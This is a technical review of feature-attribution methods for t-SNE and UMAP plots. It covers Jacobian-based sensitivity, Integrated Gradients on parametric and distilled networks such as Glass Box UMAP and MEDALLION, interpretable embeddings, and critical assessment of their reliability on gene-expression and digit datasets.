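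In this form the Hessian has no inverse, because t-SNE's loss has zero curvature in three directions. The loss depends only on the distances between points, so shifting the whole plot horizontally, shifting it vertically, or rotating it leaves the loss unchanged.

Two points on a line are enough to show both the problem and the remedy. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(y_1 - y_2 - u)^2$, where $u$ is the gap that the features call for. The Hessian and the mixed derivative are

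$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} -1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $u$ grows by 1, the gap between the points must grow by 1. The first point could move by 1 and the second by 0, or the first by 5 and the second by 4, and the loss would be the same. Zabel and colleagues use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse $H^+$, which inverts the Hessian in the directions that have curvature and returns zero in the others. Here $-H^+B = (0.5, -0.5)$, the solution with the least total squared movement. In a full t-SNE plot, the pseudoinverse likewise keeps the average position still and removes any overall rotation.

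This convention is sensible, but it affects the derivatives. In the example, both points get a derivative of 0.5 even if only one row of the data changed. With eight samples, if a change moves one sample by 1 relative to the rest, that sample appears to move by 7/8 and each of the others by 1/8 in the opposite direction. The rate of change of the distance between two points doesn't depend on the convention, so it is safer to interpret than the movement of either point.

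Nearly flat directions are harder to deal with. When two clusters are far apart, shifting one of them slightly may barely affect the loss. Inverting a curvature of 0.001 multiplies a force by 1,000, but a program that rounds the curvature down to zero removes the force entirely. The largest derivatives in a plot may therefore depend on the numerical cutoff for rounding.

| | Through the optimisation steps | Finished layout, one point free | Finished layout, all points free |
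|---|---|---|---|
| Other points | Follow their original paths | Stay fixed | Move in response |
| Matrix to invert | None | 2 × 2 for each point | $2N \times 2N$ |
| Derivatives | $2D$ for each point | $2D$ for each point | $2N \times ND$ in total |
| Score for a feature | Change in distance from the origin | Length of the movement | Sum of absolute movements along the axes |
| When it runs | During t-SNE | After t-SNE | After t-SNE |

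The joint calculation is slow and needs a lot of memory. Zabel and colleagues found that running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of samples and in proportion to the number of features, so 10,000 samples take about a thousand times as long as 1,000. Moderate datasets took less than an hour on an ordinary server, but the researchers describe datasets of more than 10,000 samples as demanding. With 100 genes, the Jacobian has 200 million entries for 1,000 cells and would have 4.5 trillion for the 149,482 cells in one of their datasets. Their program avoids storing some of the large intermediate matrices by computing only their products with vectors, but their single-cell analysis still used a random sample of 1,000 cells.

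### Antibiotic genes in *Streptomyces*

The first dataset tracks the soil bacterium *Streptomyces coelicolor* as it runs out of phosphate. Zabel and colleagues used the 396 most variable genes, measured at eight timepoints and averaged over three replicates. t-SNE separated the first three timepoints from the last five, which matches a known switch in the bacterium's metabolism.

The Jacobian treats each gene at each timepoint as a separate input, giving 3,168 inputs. Zabel and colleagues scored each input by summing the absolute values of its derivatives over all 16 plot coordinates. Like other sums of absolute effects, this score can change when the plot is rotated. Using the length of each point's movement instead would avoid that. The highest scores belonged to a group of neighbouring genes that produce the antibiotic actinorhodin, at timepoints five to eight and especially the sixth.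 These genes switch on sharply at that stage. A separate analysis of the bacterium's proteins also ranked the actinorhodin pathway first.

Zabel and colleagues conclude that the result links the separation of the late timepoints to a specific biological process. The link is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. The force in t-SNE is proportional to how much neighbours differ in a gene, so genes that change sharply between the late timepoints tend to get high scores there. Ranking the genes by their variance over those timepoints might have produced the same list without any derivatives. A high score also means only that the layout would respond to a small change in the gene, not that the gene separated the early samples from the late ones.

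They also use the Jacobian $J$ to estimate how measurement error affects the plot. If $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the errors in the features, the covariance of the errors in the positions is approximately

$$\Sigma_y \approx J\,\Sigma_x\,J^\top.$$

When Zabel and colleagues drew random layouts from this distribution, most timepoints hardly moved. The sixth timepoint moved between the two before it and the two after it, which makes sense for a bacterium in transition. A plain t-SNE plot wouldn't have shown this movement.

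How far a point moves is less certain, because the calculation treats the errors in different genes as independent, and genes in one pathway often rise and fall together. If errors in 20 genes each move a point by 0.1 along the same line, the typical total shift is 0.45 when the errors are independent and 2 when they are fully shared.

### Immune cells

The other dataset records gene activity in immune cells from eight donors. In the plot of 1,000 cells, the most sensitive positions were along the border between CD4 and CD8 T cells, two similar types that t-SNE didn't clearly separate. More surprisingly, cells in the dense centre of a cluster, such as the monocyte cluster, were often more sensitive than cells at its edge.

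Liu and colleagues had found the reverse, with singularity scores highest at the edges of clusters when the perplexity was suitable. Both results can be right, because the singularity score measures only how weakly a point is held in place, while the Jacobian also includes the force that a change in the input exerts on it. Where cells are crowded together, $\sigma_i$ is small, so the same change in a gene has a larger effect on the neighbour probabilities, twice as large if the neighbours are half as far away. Some of the sensitivity in the centres may therefore reflect the density of the data rather than doubt about where the cells belong.

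Zabel and colleagues then averaged the cells of each type from each donor, which gave 48 samples. The Jacobian was strongly diagonal, so each sample's position depended mostly on its own genes. They take this as a sign that the samples are embedded fairly independently. But the other samples' influences must add up to minus the sample's own, so the Jacobian would also look diagonal if each of the 47 others had an influence of about 2 per cent. A diagonal Jacobian shows that no single other sample matters much. It is also reassuring for methods that hold the other points fixed, because those points would hardly have moved. There is much less reason to expect this in the *Streptomyces* data, which has only eight samples.

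The 48 samples also show why sensitivity and uncertainty differ. The CD4 T cells were highly sensitive, but their gene activity varied little from cell to cell, so their estimated positions were fairly certain. Dendritic cells were less sensitive, but their gene activity varied much more, and their positions were more uncertain.

However, each point represents an average, while the input variance in this calculation is the variance between individual cells. With about 3,100 cells per sample, the error of an average would typically be more than 50 times smaller than the spread of the cells. The ellipses in the plot therefore show roughly where single cells might fall and greatly exaggerate the uncertainty in the average. The linear approximation also may not be accurate for changes as large as the differences between cells.

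### Features that separate clusters

The force formula gives an awkward result for clusters. Suppose a marker gene has the value 5 in every cell of one cluster and 0 in every cell of another, while a second gene varies a little within each cluster. Take a cell in the first cluster with two neighbours in its own cluster, one 0.5 above it and one 0.5 below it in the second gene. Two cells in the other cluster differ from it by the same amounts in the second gene, but their marker value is 0. With $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$, t-SNE assigns each of the two neighbours in the cell's own cluster a probability of almost exactly 0.5.

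A small change in the second gene alters those two probabilities at a rate of 0.5. For the marker gene, all the rates are below a billionth. The cell's two close neighbours have the same marker value, so they contribute nothing to these rates, and the two cells with a different value are too far away to contribute much. The marker gene therefore scores almost zero, even though it alone separates the clusters.

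Letting all the points respond doesn't help, because a small change in the marker puts almost no force on any of them. But setting the cell's marker to 0 would move the cell to the other cluster, and removing the gene from the data would merge the two clusters.

Real clusters are less extreme, but some of the evidence fits. On handwritten digits, Scicluna and colleagues' class averages highlighted pixels that varied within a digit class. Meneses and colleagues removed the 15 of 64 pixels that Corbugy and colleagues' method ranked highest for images of the digit 0, then reran t-SNE. The zeros moved closer to the 5s and 9s but largely kept their own cluster, whereas removing the pixels that FADEx ranked highest mixed them with the 8s. Removing a pixel is a large change, and FADEx's regression covers a much wider area than a derivative does.

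However, in simulated data, Scicluna and colleagues found higher average scores for the features that defined the clusters, at every separation they tried. Some neighbourhoods may have reached across the gaps between clusters, which is likely when clusters are small compared with the perplexity.

A related difficulty arises with features that have only two values, such as whether a virus has a particular mutation. The derivative describes the effect of a tiny fraction of a mutation, which can't occur. The slope at 0 or 1 doesn't show whether the full change would move the sequence to another cluster.

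Each derivative also applies to only one of many possible layouts, since t-SNE's loss is non-convex, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) examines how many layouts have a gradient of zero, and each of these has its own Jacobian. Zabel and colleagues recommend running t-SNE from several random starts, choosing a representative layout, and only then computing its derivatives. Computing them for two or three layouts would be worthwhile, since a gene that ranks first in only one is a poor candidate for follow-up experiments.

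Applying the theorem requires differentiating a particular loss, so another embedding method needs new derivatives. Meneses and colleagues see this as the main drawback of Corbugy and colleagues' method, which uses formulas specific to t-SNE. This is less of an obstacle for Zabel and colleagues, whose program derives the second derivatives automatically from code for the loss. They name UMAP as the obvious next step.

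Extending this approach to UMAP would take more than a new formula. UMAP's neighbour list changes abruptly as the data change, and because UMAP samples randomly, the gradient may not be zero at a finished layout. A derivative that treats the neighbour list as fixed would still describe changes in the data too small to alter the list.

### Insight-SNE

*Insight-SNE* (Corbugy, Septon and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive tool based on the one-point derivatives. The user draws around some points in a t-SNE plot and sees each feature's average value and importance for that group. When the user chooses a feature, the tool colours the points by its value and draws an arrow on each point to show where that point would move if the value increased.

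Four experienced t-SNE users tried the tool on a dataset of zoo animals. All four found it helpful and said the explanations were easy to use once they understood the idea behind them, though two found that idea hard at first. Two doubted that the tool would work as well on a larger dataset. One thought the arrows merely repeated the colours, which suggested to the researchers that he hadn't fully understood the difference between a feature's value and its effect. The study recorded users' opinions but didn't test whether they drew correct conclusions.

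The users also asked for a better way to compare two groups, because people reading a t-SNE plot usually want to know why one cluster differs from another. One user suggested showing both groups' importance scores side by side, which would be easy to add. But if both clusters are compact and far apart, the feature that separates them could be near the bottom of both lists.

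## Neural networks that make Integrated Gradients applicable

A derivative at a single point can't show which features separate that point from a distant cluster. Integrated Gradients is better suited to this because it adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline to the point. But it needs a differentiable function defined along that path, which a neural network provides and t-SNE and UMAP don't.

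There are two ways to train such a network. Parametric t-SNE and parametric UMAP use the embedding method's own loss $C$ and adjust the network's weights $\theta$ instead of the positions. Distillation starts from a finished plot and trains the network to reproduce its positions $y_i$:

$$\text{own loss:}\quad \min_\theta\, C\bigl(f_\theta(x_1),\dots,f_\theta(x_n)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{distillation:}\quad \min_\theta\, \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2.$$

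A network trained on the method's own loss produces the plot, so its attributions describe the function that placed the points. However, this plot differs from the one standard t-SNE or UMAP would have produced. Distillation lets an analyst keep an existing plot, such as a published one, but the attributions then describe a surrogate model.

Feito-Casares and colleagues applied SHAP to a network trained with UMAP's loss and estimated each score from randomly sampled sets of features. Gradient methods don't need this sampling, and for some networks they don't need the integral in Integrated Gradients either.

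### Glass Box UMAP

Arcadia Science's *From black box to glass box* (2025), from a biotechnology company, trains parametric UMAP with a restricted network. Its linear layers have no bias, which is the constant that a layer normally adds to its output. Between the layers it uses the activation function

$$\text{PReLU}(z) = \max(0, z) + a\,\min(0, z),$$

which keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by a learned number $a$.

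For a given input, each PReLU therefore multiplies its value by either 1 or $a$, depending on the sign. The whole network becomes a chain of matrix multiplications, which is equivalent to a single matrix. A tiny change in the input doesn't alter the signs, so this matrix is also the Jacobian $J(x)$. Hence

$$f(x) = J(x)\,x, \qquad c_{ij} = J_{ij}(x)\,x_j, \qquad \sum_j c_{ij} = f_i(x),$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to coordinate $i$. With biases, part of the coordinate would belong to no feature.

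For example, a network without biases can compute $f(x) = x_1 - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, which returns the smaller of its two inputs. At the input (1, 3), the second term is zero, the Jacobian is (1, 0), and the contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0. At (3, 1), the Jacobian is (0, 1), and the contributions are 0 and 1.

These contributions are the same as Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies the value at every unit by $\alpha$ and changes no signs, so $J(\alpha x) = J(x)$. The Jacobian is constant along the line from zero to $x$, and the integral has nothing to do:

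$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}(x) = x_j\int_0^1 J_{ij}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha = x_j\,J_{ij}(x) = c_{ij}.$$

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves a more general version, for any function with $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ and $k \ge 1$. Integrated Gradients then needs only one forward and backward pass, instead of one for each of the usual 20 to 300 points.

In May 2026 the company released the method as a Python package, described in Arcadia Science's *Glass Box UMAP* (2026). The example in Glass Box UMAP's *Basic Usage* guide is a set of 178 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements. The first wine has a horizontal coordinate of 2.579. Proline contributes 0.589 of this, flavanoids 0.583, magnesium 0.405 and colour intensity −0.052, and the 13 contributions add up to the coordinate. (The guide says that proline and flavanoids account for more than half of it, but they come to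 45 per cent.)

### What "exact" covers

Glass Box UMAP's *Methodology* page describes these contributions as "exact, not estimates", in contrast to those from SHAP and LIME. It reports that these contributions add up to the coordinates with an error of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is the computer's rounding error.

The contributions add up exactly to the coordinate, but so do those from many other ways of dividing it. For the network that returns the smaller number, the contributions at (1, 3) are 1 and 0. The Shapley values from the same baseline, which can be computed exactly for two features, are 0.5 and 0.5, and they also sum to 1. An exact sum therefore shows that no part of the coordinate is left over, but not that each feature received the right share.

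The zero baseline is also less neutral than it sounds, because it stands for the average data point. According to Glass Box UMAP's *Source code for glass_box_umap.core*, the package subtracts the average of the data before it computes anything. A network without biases maps zero to zero, so this average point always sits at the origin of the plot. The contributions for a wine therefore explain how it differs from an average of three grape varieties, which may resemble none of them.

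According to the guide, flavanoids push one variety to the right and another to the left. The first has more flavanoids than average and the second has less, so their centred values have opposite signs. If the derivative has the same sign for both varieties, their contributions must also have opposite signs. If the values were measured from the second variety's average instead, flavanoids would push the first variety to the right.

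A feature's contribution to each axis still depends on the plot's arbitrary rotation. The package can combine these contributions into the length of the feature's arrow, which stays the same however the plot is rotated.

A more serious qualification is that Glass Box UMAP's default network, shown on its *Custom Encoders* page, also contains layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the input doubles both the values and their standard deviation, so the output stays the same, and the argument about $J(\alpha x)$ no longer applies. The published code avoids this by treating the standard deviation as a constant when it computes the Jacobian.

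A simple function shows the effect of that shortcut:

$$y = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}.$$

At (3, 4) the position is 0.6. Treating the square root as a constant 5 gives the two features contributions of 0.6 and 0, which add up exactly to the position. Multiplying the true derivatives by the features' values gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to 0. Raising the second feature from 4 to 5 moves the point from 0.60 to 0.51, so that feature affects the position even though treating the square root as constant gives it a contribution of zero.

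The contributions equal Integrated Gradients only for a network whose normalisation is frozen at the point being explained. Arcadia Science describes the network as "homogeneous of order 1 at inference", meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, but this is also true only of the frozen version. Users can register their own network without normalisation layers, and the derivation then holds as written.

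Because of normalisation, the default network also gives practically the same position to every point in the same direction from the average, however far away it is. Doubling a wine's deviation from the average in all 13 measurements, for example, would leave it in practically the same spot.

This may partly explain why Glass Box UMAP's default network could not unroll the Swiss roll, a dataset shaped like a rolled-up sheet. A straight line outward from the middle of the roll can cross two layers of the sheet, and the default network can't distinguish the crossings. The paper's *Comparison to UMAP* fitted both methods from ten random starts on each of nine datasets. The closest of the 100 resulting pairs of plots looked very similar for every dataset except the Swiss roll, though taking the closest of 100 pairs is a generous standard.

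Different random starts also give different contributions. In its original analysis of bone-marrow cells, Arcadia Science planned for 16 fits and averaged each gene's contributions over them. Its error bars show the standard error of that average, which for 16 fits is a quarter of the standard deviation across fits. A biologist with only one plot can therefore expect its gene ranking to be less certain than these bars suggest.

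### MEDALLION and MEDAL

Jung and colleagues chose distillation. Their method, MEDALLION, trains a network $\hat f_\theta$ to copy a finished embedding by minimising the distillation loss, $\mathcal{L}_d(\theta)$. It then computes Integrated Gradients separately for each plot coordinate $l$ and adds up the absolute values:

$$\Delta_j(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{d}\bigl\lvert \mathrm{IG}^{(l)}_j(x)\bigr\rvert.$$

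This sum, too, can change when someone rotates the plot. The network can have biases and any differentiable activation function, and other gradient methods can replace Integrated Gradients. The embedding can come from any method because the loss uses only the final positions.

One version of MEDALLION uses an autoencoder called MEDAL, which Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026), in *MEDAL*, developed for checking embeddings. MEDAL's encoder copies the plot, while a decoder $\hat g_\phi$ tries to rebuild the original features from the two coordinates. Training minimises

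$$\lambda_d\,\mathcal{L}_d(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_r(\theta,\phi), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r(\theta,\phi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl\lVert x_i - \hat g_\phi(\hat f_\theta(x_i))\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where the weight $\lambda_d$ is large enough to keep the encoder almost exactly on the given positions. If the encoder drifted away from them, the reconstruction error would mix the information lost by the plot with the encoder's own mistakes. Chang and colleagues therefore discard every run that doesn't reach a near-zero distillation loss. Two to five hidden layers were enough in practice.

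A network that reaches that threshold may still give meaningless attributions. Chang and colleagues note that a sufficiently large network can fit arbitrary targets on a finite set of training points. It could reproduce a plot of randomly scattered dots, and Integrated Gradients would still return feature scores for it. Chang and colleagues also warn that MEDAL inherits the failures of the embedding it copies, including any spurious structure.

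Points that the network didn't see in training are a better test, because they show how it behaves between the training points. Chang and colleagues ran this test on UMAP plots of handwritten digits. With 6 neighbours, UMAP separated the training digits sharply, but the network placed some new digits far from their class. With 186 neighbours, several classes were squeezed together. A plot with 35 neighbours avoided both problems and gave the best reconstructions of new digits. Attributions from a network that copies the 6-neighbour plot would be hard to trust for a new digit, even if the network matched the training positions closely.

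MEDAL's reconstruction error also shows which points the plot represents badly. In a t-SNE plot of about 25,000 cells from the freshwater animal *Hydra*, the error was concentrated in specialised or developing cells, such as stinging cells and the male germline, at several perplexity settings. Jung and colleagues use these errors as a warning alongside the attributions. They don't attribute the error to features, because those attributions would also reflect how well the decoder works.

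### Perfect copies with opposite scores

Suppose two features are equal in every row of the data, and the plot's single coordinate equals their shared value. Four simple networks reproduce this plot exactly. The table gives their Integrated Gradients scores for the point (4, 4) from a baseline of (0, 0).

| Network | Position of (4, 4) | Score of the first feature | Score of the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
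| $x_1$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $\tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2$ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| $3x_1 - 2x_2$ | 4 | 12 | −8 |

The first two networks lead to opposite answers, and the last gives both features scores larger than the coordinate itself. All four satisfy completeness, so checking for it doesn't distinguish them. Testing on new data doesn't either if the two features are also equal there.

In a t-SNE plot, identical features should get equal attribution because they contribute equally to the distances. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this equal split. In a linear network, identical features receive identical updates, so the difference between their two weights stays at its random starting value. For example, starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, which gives scores of 2.8 and 1.2, and swapping the starting weights swaps the scores.

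MEDAL's reconstruction loss doesn't settle the matter, although Jung and colleagues include it to encourage the encoder to retain information from the original features. Once the encoder reproduces the plot exactly, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl\lVert x_i - \hat g_\phi(y_i)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

and the encoder no longer appears in it. All four networks in the table pass the same number to the decoder, so they have the same reconstruction error. The extra loss can influence which encoder the training happens to reach, but it gives no reason to prefer one perfect copy to another.

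When there are more features than data points, two networks can place every point identically but give the features different scores, even if no features are exact duplicates. Jung and colleagues describe one of their datasets as 6,912 genes measured in immune cells taken from a collection of 3,292 cells. Thousands of different weighted sums of those genes must then equal zero in every cell. Adding such a sum to the network's output leaves every point where it was but changes the scores of individual genes. New cells would help tell the two networks apart, because the sum would usually not be zero for them and they would land in the wrong place.

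This problem is behind Jung and colleagues' own warning about accurate copies. They write that MEDALLION interprets the observed embedding "rather than directly explaining the original DR [dimensionality reduction] algorithm." They add that there are generally no true attributions to compare against.

Training the network on UMAP's own loss doesn't remove the ambiguity. UMAP builds its neighbour graph from the features before training starts, and the loss then depends on the network only through the positions it gives the training points. If two features are identical, a network can therefore use either one and have the same loss. The attributions are still correct for the network that produced the plot, but another training run may produce the same plot with the attribution on the other feature.

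A simple precaution is to run PCA before training. PCA gives identical features identical weights, so they get equal scores when the software converts the derivatives back to the original features. PCA also removes every direction in which the training data don't vary. Arcadia Science took this precaution in its bone-marrow analysis, using 50 principal components. Genes that are similar but not identical remain a problem, and the most direct way to measure its size is to train several networks and compare their scores.

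### Baselines and the space between clusters

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, but this doesn't carry over to a plot coordinate, because the position of zero on the plot is arbitrary. MEDALLION's formula accepts any baseline, and Jung and colleagues don't report which one they used in their tests.

The usual baseline is an input of all zeros. For gene activity, this represents a cell in which every gene is silent, and no living cell is like that. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) also points out that features near zero get almost no score from this baseline, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the feature's value and the baseline. If a silent gene distinguishes a cell type, that gene will score zero in exactly those cells. The same paper considers random noise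 as an alternative, but notes that noise is itself an outlier the network has never seen.

Using the average of the data as the baseline gives silent genes a score but ignores genes that happen to be at their average level. The average may also lie in the empty space between clusters. A real cell from another cluster is usually a better baseline, because the scores then show which genes account for the distance between the two cells in the plot. An analyst can repeat the calculation with several cells from that cluster to see how much the scores change.

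Even between two real cells, the straight line may cross a region without data, where training does not constrain the network's output. Suppose one cluster lies around (0, 0) and another around (10, 10), with features A and B varying independently inside each. The plot puts the first cluster at 0 and the second at 20. One network might switch from 0 to 20 when A passes 5, and another when B passes 5. Both reproduce the plot exactly and place new members of either cluster correctly. But with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes all 20 units to A in the first network and to B in the second.

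A and B aren't duplicates in this example, but each separates the clusters, which is enough to cause the problem. The entire score comes from the gap between the clusters, where the network's behaviour is a by-product of its design and random initialization. When a frozen t-SNE layout makes a point jump from one cluster to the other, Integrated Gradients misses the jump and the attributions sum to too little. The network replaces the jump with a steep slope, which corrects the sum, but the division between A and B is unreliable and the completeness check does not detect this.

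Steep slopes also make the integral hard to compute. If the whole rise takes up 1 per cent of the path, 20 evenly spaced points will miss it four times out of five, and the estimate will be close to zero. Otherwise, one point will land on the slope and the estimate will be five times too large. The completeness check does help here, because it shows that the calculation needs more points.

A curved path through real data points, such as a series of developing cells, would also satisfy completeness and stay closer to the data than a straight one. It can't help when there are no data points between two clusters.

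MEDAL's decoder could help identify parts of a path that are unlike the training data. Chang and colleagues trained MEDAL on retina cells from one macaque and then applied it to cells from a second. The new cells were shifted in the embedding and had higher reconstruction errors, especially microglia and the cells of blood vessels. An analyst could compute the same error at points between the baseline and the cell being explained. A high error would be a reason to distrust the gradient there, though a low error wouldn't prove that credit was divided correctly among the input features.

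### How the networks respond to noise

In *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections*, Dennig and Keim (2026) measured how far such networks move a point when its features change slightly. They trained networks to copy UMAP and t-SNE plots of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of clothing photographs (Fashion-MNIST). For each class, they then chose one typical image, called an anchor, and passed 2,000 noisy copies of it through the network. The noise was weak enough that people could still recognise the images.

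Let $z_0$ be the position of an anchor and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ the positions of its noisy copies. The first two measures are the mean displacement and the displacement bias:

$$D_{\text{dev}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert z_i - z_0\rVert, \qquad D_{\text{bias}} = \Bigl\lVert \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N z_i - z_0\Bigr\rVert.$$

If one copy moves one unit to the left and another moves one unit to the right, the mean displacement is 1 and the bias is 0. If both move one unit to the right, both measures are 1. The third measure is the share of noisy copies that end up closer to another class's anchor than to their own.

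The table shows results for UMAP plots of the digits, averaged over ten runs. The small network has three hidden layers of 512 units and the large one has six of 1,024. The copying error is the mean squared distance from the UMAP positions on test images. Trustworthiness is a standard measure of whether neighbours in the plot are also neighbours in the data, and its best value is 1.

| Network | Copying error | Trustworthiness | Mean displacement | Displacement bias | Closer to another anchor |
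|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.829 | 0.859 | 1.80 | 1.76 | 29.4% |
| Small, with Jacobian penalty | 0.676 | 0.858 | 0.265 | 0.233 | 0.6% |
| Large | 0.855 | 0.867 | 0.562 | 0.524 | 6.9% |
| Large, with Jacobian penalty | 0.668 | 0.865 | 0.207 | 0.180 | 0.3% |

The Jacobian penalty adds $\lambda\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2$ to the training loss, which discourages large derivatives at the training points. It cut the small network's displacement by 85 per cent and hardly changed trustworthiness. In the t-SNE plots of the digits, that network's displacement fell from 24.8 to 5.03. The large network's displacement fell by 28 to 63 per cent across the four combinations of data and embedding method.

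On the clothing photographs, the small networks that copied the UMAP plot had errors of 0.293 without the penalty and 0.279 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Yet the noise moved the anchors by 0.863 without the penalty and 0.465 with it. Networks that copy a plot about equally well can therefore respond very differently to small changes in the features, and gradient attributions are computed from those responses. Dennig and Keim didn't compute attributions, so their results don't show how much the feature rankings would differ.

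In the small network, nearly all of the displacement was bias, meaning that the noisy copies moved in the same direction. This may be partly because Dennig and Keim limited pixel values to the range from black to white, so noise could only brighten a black pixel. With their settings, it would brighten the black background by about 7 per cent of the full range on average. Some pixels near the border are black in almost every digit. In ordinary training, the weights attached to an input that is always zero keep their random starting values, so the network's response to brightening such a pixel is arbitrary.

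Dennig and Keim expected the improvement because the penalty reduces local sensitivity, which is what their measures quantify. They tested one noise level and only typical images. Their results describe the networks but don't separate the networks' instability from that of UMAP or t-SNE.

The penalty also helps attribution because it favours an equal split between identical features. In the example with four perfect copies, the squared derivatives sum to 1 for either single-feature network, 0.5 for the average and 13 for $3x_1 - 2x_2$. The penalty therefore selects the average, whose equal split agrees with t-SNE. A penalty that is too strong will also flatten real differences, so an analyst should check the copying error after adding it.

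### Designs that are interpretable from the start

Another approach is to build the explanation into the embedding. In 2023, Couplet, Lambert and colleagues, in *Natively Interpretable t-SNE*, gave every data point its own weight matrix and defined its position as

$$y_i = W_i^\top x_i.$$

They then optimised the weights with the loss of multi-scale t-SNE, a version that averages over many perplexities. A point has only two coordinates but two weights for every feature, so countless matrices would produce the same position. Two additional terms narrow the choice:

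$$\sum_i\Bigl(C_i + \alpha\sum_{j\neq i} q_{ij}\lVert W_i - W_j\rVert_F + \beta\lVert W_i\rVert_1\Bigr).$$

Here $C_i$ is point $i$'s part of the t-SNE loss and $q_{ij}$ is the similarity of points $i$ and $j$ in the plot. The $\alpha$ term makes neighbours in the plot have similar weights, and the $\beta$ term pushes small weights to zero.

Couplet and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 mouse brain cells, each described by 50 principal components. They scored each plot by how well it preserved neighbourhoods of all sizes, from about 0 for random positions to 100 for perfect preservation.

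| Method | Weight matrices | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | One for all points | 25.33 |
| Multi-scale t-SNE, linear | One for all points | 36.97 |
| Multi-scale t-SNE, natively interpretable | One per point | 63.34 |
| Multi-scale t-SNE, standard | None | 64.83 |

The loss of quality at this setting is tiny and may be within the variation between runs, since the same default settings scored 64.60 in a second experiment. But the explanations differ from one part of the plot to the next. Making $\alpha$ a hundred times larger gave broader regions with similar weights but reduced the quality to 55.07. At a thousand times the default, quality fell to 34.61, below that of a single linear map. Strongly favoring few non-zero weights also reduced quality, to 49.88 at the highest $\beta$.

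The weights reproduce each position exactly, as Glass Box UMAP's do, but different weights can give the same position. For a point with feature values (2, 1) and a coordinate of 6, the weights (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 6) all work. In the experiments, the first principal component almost always had the largest weight on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Couplet and colleagues expected this because they had started the optimisation from PCA. With the highest $\beta$, the third component had the largest weight on both axes. The ranking of components therefore depends on the starting point and the penalties as well as the data.

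The method also stores a matrix for every point, which limits it to small datasets and provides no matrix for a new one. Couplet, Lambert and colleagues, in *Interpretable Parametric Neighbour Embedding* (2026), solved both problems by mixing a few shared matrices $B_k$:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{q} c_k(x)\,B_k^\top x.$$

A small neural network computes the mixing coefficients $c_k(x)$, which are positive and add up to 1. A separate matrix for each of the 23,822 cells in the mouse dataset would require about 2.4 million weights in total. Three shared matrices require 300 weights, plus about 23,000 for the network.

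The shared matrices are easy to inspect. One mainly separated two large groups of cells, known to be inhibitory and excitatory neurons. Its strongest genes included *Gad1* and *Gad2*, which mark inhibitory neurons, and *Slc17a1*, which marks excitatory ones.

However, the plot lost much of its local detail. On average, only 16 per cent of a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the data were still among its ten nearest in the plot, compared with 41 per cent for a standard t-SNE pipeline. The two methods arranged the cell clusters equally well (0.68 for both), and distances across the whole plot matched the original distances better than the standard pipeline's did (a rank correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.51). Couplet and colleagues argue that people exploring data usually care more about these larger structures. That is reasonable for telling major cell types apart, but a biologist looking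 for rare subtypes would lose the local detail that matters most for that task.

They also describe the relationship between features and positions as exact, and say that the effect of changing a feature can be predicted analytically. Such a prediction has to include the mixing coefficients, because a feature affects the position through them as well as through the matrices:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \sum_k c_k(x)\,B_k^\top + \sum_k \bigl(B_k^\top x\bigr)\,\nabla c_k(x)^\top.$$

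The displayed weights contain only the first sum. Suppose one matrix would put a point at 2, another would put it at 10, and the value of one feature determines which matrix applies. If that feature has a weight of zero in both matrices, its contribution according to the weights is zero, even though changing it moves the point from 2 to 10. Integrated Gradients, applied to the whole formula instead of the weights alone, would attribute the move to that feature.

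## Testing attributions when there is no correct answer to compare with

In that example, anyone can use the formula to work out which feature moves the point. A t-SNE or UMAP plot of real data has no such formula to give the correct scores, so researchers have tested attributions indirectly. They have generated data in which they chose the important features, removed top-ranked features to see whether the plot changed, compared the scores with a classifier's, and looked for mutations and genes that biologists already knew.

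### Planted features

Meneses and colleagues generated 2,000 points with 12 features, in three clusters of 250, 500 and 1,250. They drew each value at random between 0 and 1, then shifted a different set of four features in each cluster up or down by about 2, with noise of standard deviation 1. UMAP separated the clusters. FADEx's scores alone were enough to sort the points into almost the same three groups, and in each group the four shifted features had the highest average scores.

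Simpler rankings, such as by absolute value or by variance within a cluster, would probably have passed this test too, but the experiment didn't include them as controls. FADEx multiplies each score by the feature's own value, which is typically about 2 for a shifted feature and 0.5 for an unshifted one. Even if all 12 features moved a point equally far, the shifted ones would score about four times as high. The shifted features are also noisier, so they account for most of the differences between neighbours.

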